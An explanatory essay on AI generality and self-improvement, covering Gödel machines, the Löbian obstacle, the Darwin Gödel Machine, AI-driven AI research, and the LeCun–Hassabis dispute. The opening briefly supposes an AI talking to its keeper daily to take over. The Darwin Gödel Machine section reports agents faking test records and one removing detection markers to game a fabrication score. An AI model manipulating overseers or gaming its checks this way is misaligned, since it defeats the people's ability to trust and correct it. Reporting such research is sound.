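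Being unable to predict a system can therefore also make it harder to learn to control it. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that such limits would not stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity and taking over. Chaos by itself does seem a weak defence, because people, unlike hurricanes, respond to things as small as a message or a payment, and an agent can see their response and try again. An AI that relied on a single remark to its keeper would probably fail, but one that talked to him every day could correct its mistakes.

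## An AI that rewrites its own mind

An agent that can't solve a problem with the methods it has may be able to give itself better ones. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that gives itself algorithms made for programming, while people have to program with parts of the brain that evolved for other work. Such an AI might find it easy to write code without bugs.

Yudkowsky offers a faculty for programming, which sounds like a specialised ability, as an example of how an AI might be more general than people. He doesn't explain the connection, but it is probably that such an AI would use programming to build its other faculties. Once it programs well enough, it can write itself a faculty for protein chemistry, then one for tax law, and so become good at subjects that people learn slowly or not at all.

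### A sense for code

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky proposed a "codic modality", a sense for program code that would work like sight. The eyes deliver only points of light, and the visual cortex turns them into edges, surfaces and objects before a person thinks about them. With a codic modality, an AI would notice a loop or a sorted list as directly as people notice a chair. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex and has to work one pixel at a time. He thought an AI with this sense might program better than people even before it matched them in general intelligence.

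The paper also distinguishes weak from strong self-improvement. Human culture improves itself weakly, because new knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get but the brains that do the learning stay the same. Self-improvement is strong when it improves whatever produces the improvements. Yudkowsky warned that self-improvement is not a shortcut to creating an AI, because a program with no intelligence could not start the process, and human programmers would have to make almost all of the early progress.

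One of Yudkowsky's examples is now out of date. A stack is a collection of data in which the last item added is the first to come off, and a programmer can store one in at least two quite different ways. In 2002, Yudkowsky thought no existing AI could work out what the two versions have in common. Today's language models routinely explain this, although nobody designed a codic sense for them. They learned to predict enormous amounts of text and code, and that training produced whatever internal representations of code they have. So AI systems did acquire something suited to programming, but they got it from training that people carried out.

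### Brain scans of programmers

In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (2020), Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues scanned the brains of 24 adults reading short Python programs and 19 adults reading programs in ScratchJr, a picture-based programming language for young children. The volunteers had to work out what each program would do. In other trials they solved equivalent problems written in English, which let the researchers separate the effort of reading code from the effort of solving the problem.

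Code produced more activity than the English versions across the multiple demand system, a network in the frontal and parietal lobes that people use for many difficult tasks, including logic and holding things in memory. The brain's language regions responded weakly to Python, and no more strongly to ScratchJr than to meaningless words. The researchers found no region specialised for code. A few visual areas responded strongly to ScratchJr, probably because of its colourful icons.

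Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, studied 15 experts with an average of 11 years' experience. They compared real Python with scrambled Python and found activity in much the same frontal and parietal areas. It overlapped most with activity during formal logic problems, less with mathematics, and little with language or a simple attention task. The researchers could tell about two times in three whether someone was reading a loop or an "if" statement from the pattern of activity in these areas. Using the early visual cortex, they were right only 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

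A later study followed 22 beginners through a programming course (Liu and Bedny, 2025, *Computer Programming Instruction Rapidly “Recycles” Logical Algorithm Representations in Fronto-Parietal Reasoning Systems*). Rosen (2025) reports in *Researchers watched students’ brains as they learned to program* that the groups of neurons that represented programs after the course had already responded before it, when the students read plain-English descriptions of the same programs. Marina Bedny, who led the study, concludes that a programming class "recycles" the brain's logic areas.

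In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky says that people adapt the visual and auditory cortex for programming. The scans count against that detail, since most of the processing seems to happen elsewhere. His 2002 version fits the scans much better. In it, he wrote that people without a sense for code are "stuck with abstract reasoning plus compilers" (a compiler translates a program into machine instructions), and abstract reasoning is roughly what the scans show. His premise requires only that people have no evolved faculty for programming, which is accepted in all these studies.

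The weaker part of the argument is the belief that a purpose-built faculty would be far better. Brain scans show where activity occurs, which is little evidence of how well another design could work. If programming is mostly logic, people already have a fairly suitable faculty, and the comparison to a blind painter is exaggerated. But people can keep only a handful of things in mind at once, and a bug may depend on a dozen, so there is clearly room for improvement. Participants in the studies also only had to read short programs. *Reading and Calculation Neural Systems and Their Weighted Adaptive Use* mentions a 2020 study of people writing code, which found activity in right-hemisphere regions involved in spatial ability and planning.

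### Changing only what it can prove

An AI that edits its own code could easily make itself worse, and a damaged AI might not notice. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical machine that avoids this by changing itself only when it has proved that the change will help. Its aim is to maximise

*u* = E[ *r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*) ],

where *r* is the reward at each step, *T* is the last step of the machine's life and E stands for the expected value.

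The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its starting code, the rewards, and whatever is known about its environment. The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now gives a higher *u* than leaving the code alone. When the searcher finds such a pair, the machine switches. The new program may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

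Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns one point every 10 steps, for a total of 100. It considers a rewrite that takes 100 steps to install, doubles its earnings afterwards and deletes the proof searcher. That would earn 180 points. Suppose also that the unchanged machine would find a better rewrite 50 steps later, one that also takes 100 steps to install but quadruples its earnings. Leaving the code alone is then worth 5 + 340 = 345 points, so if the axioms are true, there is no proof that switching now is better, and the machine waits.

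Schmidhuber calls the machine's rewrites globally optimal because the proof has to take such alternatives into account, but they are optimal only relative to the axioms and the starting program. Even with unlimited computing power, the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, and a real machine would also have to ignore improvements whose proofs take too long to find. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, since without a proof "humans cannot do much either".

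That underrates trial and error. People adopt most medicines and most changes to software because they worked in tests. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI system that writes code. The tool may help in one set-up and confuse the system in another, and nobody has axioms that would let them prove which will happen.

### Trusting an equally strong successor

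Proof causes a further difficulty when the new version will also act on proofs. Before a machine can approve such a successor, it has to establish that whatever the successor proves is true. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem that gets in the way, which Martin Löb published in 1955. For any formal system Σ with enough arithmetic, and any statement *X*:

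If Σ proves "if Σ proves *X*, then *X* is true", then Σ proves *X*.

So if Σ could prove for *every* statement that its own proofs are reliable, it would prove every statement, including 1 = 2.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose Σ proves "if Σ proves *X*, then *X* is true". Adding the assumption that *X* is false gives a larger system, which proves that Σ doesn't prove *X*. This is the same as proving that the added assumption doesn't contradict Σ, so the larger system proves its own consistency and must be inconsistent. The assumption that *X* is false therefore contradicts Σ, so Σ proves *X*.

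A machine can still check any single proof its successor produces, but it can't approve all the successor's future proofs in advance. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests forbidding the successor to act, so that it serves only as a theorem-proving assistant. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

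A machine can also approve a successor that uses a weaker system than its own, but then every generation is weaker than the last. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, they studied agents that may build a successor only after proving that doing so serves their goal. They also found two ways to construct an endless series of agents in which each can justify the next and none falls below a chosen strength. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions another partial solution, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which a system assigns almost exactly correct probabilities to its own beliefs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle affects several standard logics of knowledge and belief, and proposes two that avoid it.

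In practice the obstacle rules out much less than it seems to. An employer can hire a programmer without first proving that all her future conclusions will be true. An AI that accepts good evidence instead of proof can likewise build an equal or stronger successor, at some risk of being wrong. The risk adds up over many generations. If each handover has a 99.9% chance of going well, the chance that a thousand in a row all go well is only about 37%.

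### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with tests. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software, and repeats this cycle:

1. Choose an agent from an archive of all the usable agents so far, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have that agent read the records of its own test results, propose a new feature, and add it to its own code.
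3. Test the new agent on programming tasks.
4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Mediocre agents stay in the archive because one of them may lead to a better one. After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it was given from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes included better editing tools and a way to review their own solutions. The agents improved less when the original agent made all the changes, or when each new agent had to build on the latest one.

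In February 2026, OpenAI reported serious faults in SWE-bench Verified. Some of its problems had been in the training data of leading models, and many of its tests rejected correct answers. These faults make the scores less reliable, but they don't explain the improvement, since the first and last agents used the same language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The main limitation is that the agents changed the tools and instructions around the model but never the model itself. They also couldn't change how the archive worked or how the system chose parents. Zhang and colleagues say that agents could in principle retrain their own models, but left this for later because of the cost.

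Some agents also cheated. Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, described an agent that faked a record of tests it had never run. When the team began scoring agents on avoiding such fabrications, one got a perfect score by removing the markers the team used to detect them. A machine that requires proof would reject such a change if its axioms described the real goal, but it could exploit a badly written goal just as thoroughly.

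Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with higher coding scores is also better at improving itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which instead judges an agent by its whole line of descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that other systems, such as Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

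### AI systems that work on AI

AI companies already use their systems to improve the next ones, but nearly all the figures on this come from the companies themselves. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. The saving grows when a program splits larger tables into blocks and applies the method repeatedly. Tables with about a million rows need 19% fewer multiplications than with the 1969 method.

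AlphaEvolve also made one part of the code for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. That part must have taken about a twentieth of the total. Since AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, this is a small case of strong self-improvement.

Anthropic has tested its models by asking them to speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the speed-up rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold over successive models. In September 2026 the company said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to assess this, so the percentage is less certain than it looks. The company also reported finding no sustained doubling in its rate of progress.

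These results are compatible, because a large gain on one task may do little for a whole project. If writing such code took 30% of a project's time and became 52 times faster, the project would finish only about 1.4 times faster. People would still have to choose the questions and wait for experiments to run.

In 2002, Yudkowsky described a stage at which an AI does a significant share of the work on itself while progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. In the next stage, the AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it. If Anthropic's figures are roughly right, the company is probably between these two stages.

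### Code without bugs

A program is free of bugs if it does what its specification requires for every input. No tool can check this for every program, but a programmer can avoid the problem by writing only programs that she can prove correct. The seL4 team did this for an operating system kernel, writing about 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

AI systems are making such proofs easier to produce. In a 2025 test by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, language models had to write short programs along with proofs that a computer could check. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Models have improved a great deal since. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them with Lean proofs.

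Large AI-written programs usually have no such proof. Genewein and colleagues cite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript. An AI system translated its 500,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, a full proof would need over 11 million lines. Genewein and colleagues also report that an AI system discovered nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of Linux. This supports Yudkowsky's low opinion of human programmers, but an AI that can find bugs in human code may still write buggy code.

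Proofs do seem to work where people use them. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested compilers with millions of random programs and found bugs in every compiler. CompCert, which has a computer-checked proof, had a few bugs in its unproved parts, but the researchers found none in the part the proof covered.

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. "Sort this list" is easy to state exactly, but "drive safely" isn't. So Yudkowsky's prediction looks reasonable for software with an exact specification, and AI systems may achieve what he predicted without rewriting themselves. For other software, an AI would have to find out what people want, and a sense for code would be little help with that.

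### What a rewrite can and can't change

Self-modification can help a lot when the obstacle lies in the agent's methods. On the problem of 21 pigeons and 20 holes, for example, giving itself the ability to count would help a solver more than any faster processor could. An AI could also learn new methods, run more efficiently and add memory. Yampolskiy points out that buying more memory doesn't make a system better at improving itself, but inventing a better kind of memory might.

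Other limits apply to every possible method. Suppose someone has to sort ten cards using only a device that takes two cards and shows which is higher. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, and each comparison can at best halve the number that remain. Twenty-one comparisons can distinguish at most 2²¹, or 2,097,152, orders, so they can't always be enough. A method from 1959 always succeeds with 22. An AI couldn't reduce that to 21 by improving itself, because the proof covers every procedure that uses the device.

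The AI could still avoid the bound by changing the task. If the cards are numbered 1 to 10 and the AI can read the numbers, it can put each card straight into its place without comparing any two cards.

A program that rewrites itself is still a program. Its starting code and the information it receives determine all its later versions. A theorem about all programs therefore covers every version, so no rewrite will produce a tool that can decide, for every program, whether it stops. Other limits have not been proved, and a self-improving AI might refute some of them. AI systems have produced candidate refutations of one such limit, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

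Self-modification without outside information also adds little to the length of a program's shortest description. Anyone who has the starting code and knows how many steps it has run can reproduce the program's current state. A number up to 10¹⁸ takes about 60 bits to write down, so after 10¹⁸ steps the shortest description has grown by only about 60 bits. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* cites Matt Mahoney for a logarithmic limit of this kind. By Legg's theorem, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself contain about *n* bits, so a program without outside information can raise its *n* by only about 60 in 10¹⁸ steps.

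We can infer very little about practical skill from this limit. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, started with only the rules of chess and overtook a leading chess program after about four hours of playing against itself. In any case, an AI that can read and run experiments isn't cut off from the world.

### Problems with no fastest program

An AI that rewrites itself cannot find the fastest program for every problem, because some problems have no fastest program, as Manuel Blum proved in 1967. In one version of his speed-up theorem, there is a yes-or-no function *f* such that, for any program that computes *f*(*x*) in *t*(*x*) steps, another program computes it in at most log₂ *t*(*x*) steps for all but finitely many inputs *x*. If the first program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on a large enough input, the second takes at most 1,000, and a third program is faster still on larger inputs.

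Blum constructed *f* to contradict any program that is too fast. He numbered all programs and chose a function *h* that grows extremely quickly. He then defined *f* one input at a time, making *f*(*x*) differ from the answer of the lowest-numbered program *i*, up to number *x*, that had not yet been contradicted and that answers within *h*(*x* − *i*) steps. If program *i* computes *f* correctly, it is never contradicted, so it must take more than *h*(*x* − *i*) steps on nearly every input.

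Each program has to be contradicted at most once, so for large enough inputs the first *k* programs no longer matter. A program that stores a table of what happened to them can skip them and run only the later ones, for roughly *h*(*x* − *k*) steps each. Any table can be made bigger, which gives a program that is faster on large inputs.

A self-improving AI could never run out of improvements to *f*, but it would have no reliable way to get from one to the next. To write the table, it would need to know which of the first *k* programs will later be contradicted, and there is no general way to find out. Blum proved in 1971 that no procedure can take any program for a function and always return one that is significantly faster on nearly all inputs. The problems in the proof are artificial, and nobody has shown that practical problems behave like this.

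Hutter published a more encouraging result in 2002. His method starts with any program that defines a problem, however slow, and divides its time among three jobs:

- searching through all possible proofs for other programs that provably give the same answers within a provable time limit
- working out those limits for the current input
- running the program with the lowest limit found so far.

For every program *p* that has such proofs, the total time is at most

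5 × *t*(*x*) + *d* × (the time needed to compute *t*(*x*)) + *c*,

where *t*(*x*) is the proven limit for *p* on input *x*, and *d* and *c* depend on *p* but not on *x*. This doesn't contradict Blum's theorem, because Hutter's method competes only with programs whose speed someone can prove, and whose time limits are quick to compute.

Levin's search multiplies the running time by an enormous constant, while Hutter's method adds most of this overhead only once, as *c*. But *c* roughly doubles with each bit of the proof. If the proof is 1,000 bits long, about 125 characters of text, *c* is around 10³⁰¹ steps, and no real input is large enough to make that negligible. Schmidhuber argues that his Gödel machine could reduce this overhead because, unlike Hutter's method, it can replace its own proof searcher. The machine would still have to find its first useful proof with its original searcher.

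### A mind that can build its equal

Suppose people build an AI that is exactly as capable as they are. It could build its own equal, which could do the same, and so on. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, pointed out that this doesn't mean any of them could improve without limit. He calls a mind that could do so "universal", which is a different sense of the word from being able to compute or learn anything computable.

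Hall considers several reasons for doubt. Chimpanzees will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work on it, and people may have a similar limit. Early programs that learned and improved themselves, such as Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, made interesting discoveries but then stalled. To learn quickly, a mind also needs a bias towards certain kinds of answers, and a strong bias can leave it stuck.

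On the other side, evolution is a blind search that might have stalled at single-celled life but didn't. Hall finds the example of science most convincing. Individual scientists forget things, become set in their ways and die, but the scientific community keeps what they learned, and newcomers try different assumptions. He sees no upper bound on what the community can learn. If someone can build one human-level AI, someone can build a community of them, so Hall concludes that unlimited improvement is possible, even if the average person working alone falls just short of being capable of it.

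A few centuries of success are weak evidence that science will never stall. Science is also only weakly self-improving in Yudkowsky's sense, because scientists' brains have stayed much the same. If some future theory required people to keep a hundred things in mind at once, adding more people might not help, but an AI that could enlarge its working memory would have an advantage.

Hall expected any takeoff to be gradual, partly because he thought the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That was a bad guess, since programming has turned out to be one of the things AI systems do best. He also thought that turning a theory of mind into working software would take years of engineering, a reason that is harder to dismiss.

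Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, notes that an AI might improve itself infinitely many times and still remain below some fixed level. If the gains are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, their total never reaches 2. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … does. However, this sum grows slowly, needing 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20.

The gains might also grow. If each doubling of ability took half as long as the one before, starting with a year, ability would become infinite after two years. Genewein and colleagues discuss growth of this kind and expect that something would slow it down well before then in any finite system. They don't know when AI research would slow down, since AI systems have only begun to automate it.

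Even endless improvement wouldn't make the AI a perfect predictor, because every version that is a program fails to predict some sequence that another program can generate.

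## Whether imperfection shows that nothing is general: the LeCun–Hassabis dispute

No agent can solve every problem, and some researchers conclude from this that no agent is general, not even a human. Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about this conclusion in December 2025. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was about to leave Meta. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind.

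LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that humans are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, where computers easily beat people because playing well requires searching a branching tree of moves and replies, and people lack the speed and memory for it. He had already objected to the term AGI in a talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* discusses.

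Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and foundation models (large AI models trained on very broad data) as approximations of Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program. He found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

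Hassabis apparently used "universal intelligence" to mean the ability to do well at everything. Legg and Hutter's measure of the same name is an average, so an agent can score high and still fail in many environments.

The two men disagree less about existing AI. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, both said current language models fell short of human-level intelligence. Both also care about learning. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun holds that someone shows intelligence by solving a new problem without prior training. Yudkowsky and Soares give very similar advice, which is to ask how much a system learns, not how much it knows.

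### Counting what a brain could do

In a reply to Hassabis, LeCun said that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, but he also gave a calculation, which is the strongest form of his case. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, then a yes-or-no visual task, such as "Is this a cat?", is a rule that assigns an answer to every pattern of a million bits. There are 2^1,000,000 patterns, and each could have either answer, so the number of possible rules is

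2^(2^1,000,000) ≈ 2^(10^301,030).

A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. Describing each connection with 32 bits takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits in all, so brains can follow at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different rules, a vanishingly small fraction of the total.

This does show that no brain is anywhere near universal, but neither is anything else. A computer that used all 10⁹⁰ bits in Lloyd's estimate for the universe could follow at most about 2^(10⁹⁰) rules, which is also a vanishing fraction of the total. By this standard, a chimpanzee, a human and a computer the size of the universe are all about equally specialised, so it doesn't help us compare them.

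Nearly all of these rules are also useless. Under a typical one, changing the signal in a single fibre has an even chance of changing the answer from "cat" to "not a cat". Real visual tasks aren't random in this way, and neither is which mushrooms are poisonous.

### The case for specialised AI

Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues developed his position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They consider two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can specialise in almost any job, from medicine to plumbing. They object that both reasons define generality by what humans do and then hold humans up as the model of it.

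They accept that people adapt very well to tasks that mattered in evolution, but say that people can't reach a high level at many others. They describe Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, as good for a human but "not objectively good at chess", and writing a program that beats him is no longer difficult. They add that humans can't match animals that navigate by echolocation.

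They reply to Hassabis that they aren't confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, because humans are neither universal nor general in his sense. They argue that even if brains approximate Turing machines, which they call far from obvious, limits on memory, time and attention restrict people to a tiny part of the space of problems. In their view, people feel general because they can't see their own blind spots.

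Carlsen's losses to computers show that the best human can be far from the best possible player. They are weaker evidence that people adapt only to what evolution prepared them for. If Anyone Builds It gives the examples of the peregrine falcon, which dives at 240 miles per hour, and the sperm whale, which dives miles below the surface. People have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale, in machines their ancestors never needed. In a study published in 2021, blind and sighted volunteers learned some echolocation over ten weeks, judging the size and position of objects by clicking their tongues, though bats remain far better at it.

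The philosopher Nick Bostrom cites much the same facts for a different purpose. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes a passage in which he lists bats, calculators and chess programs as superhuman in narrow domains. He doesn't equate general intelligence with being the best at one thing, so an agent can have it and still be outperformed in a narrow domain.

### A test that no definition passes

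Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They call a definition that covers every computable task infeasible, because a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has practically none for each. If a definition covers less than everything, they call it inconsistent, because what it describes isn't truly general. Hassabis's definition, a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can, therefore fails their consistency requirement.

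Majumdar posed a similar dilemma but concluded only that people should state which tasks they mean. The consistency test goes further, and it works only if "general" has to mean "without exception". The word doesn't always mean that, since a general practitioner still refers some patients to surgeons.

The energy argument assumes that every task needs its own share of energy. But a child who learns to add with pencil and paper can then do any sum she has the time and paper for, without having to learn each one separately. Whether tasks as different as chemistry and law also have a lot in common is an empirical question that no definition can settle.

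Goldfeder and colleagues do offer some evidence that breadth reduces performance on individual tasks. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, because the changes that help one task undo what another needs. Many large models send each query to only some of their parts. AlphaFold succeeded partly because its designers concentrated on proteins. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to do each job worse than a specialist, unless it develops specialised parts.

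That exception is a large one, because a general agent doesn't need to be a specialist if it can build one, as people did when they wrote programs that beat Carlsen. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* makes the related point that people with computers, or in organisations, still have blind spots but are closer to general intelligence than individuals are.

### The proposed replacement for AGI

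Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead of AGI. SAI can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new tasks, since nobody could test every skill separately. They favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data by predicting parts of it, and world models, which let a system simulate the results of its actions before acting, but they don't insist on one design.

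This is sensible to measure, and it is close to what Yudkowsky calls general intelligence. SAI also requires superhuman performance and leaves out tasks that don't matter.

The researchers don't define which tasks matter, and say that the choice hardly affects their argument. But they also require that a goal be possible to assess, and the choice affects whether theirs is. Suppose one system learns chemistry in a day and law in a month, and another does the reverse. Which of them adapts faster depends on how much each subject counts.

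### Chollet's octopus and Yudkowsky's coins

François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, made a similar case in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that the no-free-lunch theorem rules out general intelligence, and that all known intelligent systems are specialised, as an octopus is in being an octopus and a human is in being human. He doubted that a newborn human brain put into an octopus's body would survive more than a few days.

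Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), using rules that predict coin tosses. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another, due to Laplace, starts without a fixed opinion. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next toss a probability of

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

of being heads. After four heads and no tails, for example, it gives heads 5/6. These are the rules' total losses over 1,000 tosses, at −log₂ *p* bits per toss, if heads come up exactly as often as expected:

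| Rule | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always 73% | 841 | 1,789 | 1,172 |
| Laplace's rule | 846 | 372 | 1,005 |

The specialist rules beat Laplace's rule by only about five bits on their own coins, and can lose to it by hundreds of bits on the wrong coin. It is natural to call Laplace's rule more general, even though it isn't the best for every coin.

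Laplace's rule also misses some patterns. If the tosses repeat heads, tails, tails, its estimate of the chance of heads approaches one in three, while a person soon sees the pattern and predicts every toss. Solomonoff's mixture would learn many patterns that people miss. Yudkowsky concludes that predictors can be informally ordered from less general to more general. The order holds for worlds like ours, which contain patterns.

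He applies the same idea to the octopus. He doesn't know whether the brain area that controls movement is like the rule that always gives 73%, and so would never adapt to eight arms, or like a version of Laplace's rule that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, and so would adapt slowly. But people also have other ways to learn. Given a console and an octopus-like robot, they could probably learn to control it by deliberate practice, as they learn to fly aeroplanes. People can also walk on the Moon, which octopuses can't do, though the Moon still resembles the Earth in many ways. For instance, past experience is still a guide to the future there.

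Chollet also argued that children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that children almost always grow up among people, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without them. He added that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge by playing against itself for three days. This result is limited evidence about intelligence in general, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games quickly.

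Chollet's later position is closer to Yudkowsky's. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and called human intelligence general "in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues regard that phrase as a contradiction, though they say their own definition resembles his more than any other.

### From "not perfect" to "nothing remarkable"

Yudkowsky expected people to misuse examples like his irreversible hash. In the Arbital article he describes a bad argument that runs roughly as follows:

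1. Some small agents can solve problems that much larger superintelligences can't.
2. So no intelligence is perfectly general, and there is only a continuum of agents that solve more and more problems.
3. So there is nothing remarkable about how much more widely humans learn than chimpanzees, and no reason to expect a sharp jump in generality from an AI.

He offers four names for the mistake. The continuum fallacy is denying a difference because there is no sharp line, such as concluding that nobody is bald because no single lost hair makes a person bald. The nirvana fallacy is dismissing something real because it falls short of an ideal. A false dichotomy is treating two options as the only ones, here perfect generality or no generality. His own term, the straw superpower fallacy, appears to mean treating a claim of great ability as a claim of unlimited ability, and then refuting the unlimited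 claim.

The first half of step 2 is correct, since no intelligence is perfectly general, but the rest doesn't follow. Suppose that out of 1,000 subjects, one species can learn 3, another 4 and another 900. None is perfect, but the jump from 4 to 900 needs an explanation. Even if there were a species for every number in between, 900 would still be far more than 4.

Chollet's 2017 essay comes closest to making this mistake. He went from a theorem about all possible problems to the claim that general intelligence doesn't exist, and used that claim to argue against a prediction about what an AI could do in the actual world. Goldfeder and colleagues fall into the false dichotomy when they conclude that human intelligence isn't "general in any meaningful way". But they don't go on to step 3. They say that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", which is most of what Yudkowsky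 means by general.

The writer Kevin Kelly makes a different argument. The Intrinsic Perspective, a newsletter, lists his objections to fears of superintelligence, including that intelligence has more than one dimension and that humans don't have general-purpose minds. If intelligence has many dimensions, it may be impossible to say whether a parrot is more intelligent than an octopus. In 2007 a young chimpanzee called Ayumu beat university students at remembering where numerals had flashed on a screen, although people later did about as well after practising.

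So one species may be ahead on one dimension and behind on another. This isn't one of Yudkowsky's fallacies, because it doesn't start from a demand for perfection. But it doesn't show that all minds are equally broad either, since Ayumu's memory for numerals didn't help him learn algebra.

Yudkowsky's diagnosis removes a bad argument against a sharp jump in AI generality, but that isn't evidence that such a jump will happen.

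### From "universal in principle" to "able in practice"

The opposite mistake is to conclude that an agent can do or learn anything in practice because it can run any program. Hassabis is careful to say "in theory", but his point about Turing machines supports much less than it seems to.

Carlsen, for example, could in principle find a superhuman move by running a chess engine with pencil and paper. A laptop running such an engine does roughly ten billion simple operations in one second. At one operation a second, without breaks, he would need a little over 300 years to work through that second of calculation and find the move.

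Universal computation is also too common to explain what is special about people, since any laptop with unlimited memory would be capable of it. Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that a large language model connected to an external memory could simulate a universal Turing machine without further training, though the demonstration depended on instructions he wrote.

If Hassabis means that a brain or an AI model could learn every computable pattern by observation alone, the flipping argument shows he is wrong about any system that is a program. If he means that, for each computable task, someone could teach the system a program that does it, he is probably right, but then the teacher has to supply the program.

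Hassabis's remark about the invention of chess is better evidence that human intelligence is general. People have invented games, sciences and aircraft with real brains in limited time, and this evidence doesn't depend on the theory of Turing machines.

The physicist David Deutsch makes a bolder claim than Hassabis. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. He reasons that thinking is a kind of computation and that a universal computer can carry out any computation, so the only possible obstacles are speed and memory, which people can increase with paper and machines.

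An agent can carry out a computation without understanding it, though. Given the right program, a clerk could work through an alien's thoughts one step at a time and have no idea what they were about. Deutsch could answer that the clerk might study the steps until they made sense. That is possible, but it could take a million years or more.

The proof about red and blue numbers up to 7,825 is a good test of his claim. It takes up about 200 terabytes, and reading it nonstop at 25 characters a second would take roughly 250,000 years. People understand how the solver works and why its proof is reliable, so in Deutsch's sense they can probably explain the result. But few would claim to see why the pattern fails at 7,825 and not earlier.

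Even if Deutsch is right, people aren't perfect problem solvers. Someone can explain why a random string is hard to recover from its hash and be no closer to recovering it.

### Blue cars and red cars

Part of this dispute is about words, as LeCun said, but agreeing on the words would still leave open how close an agent that is good at one thing is to being good at another.

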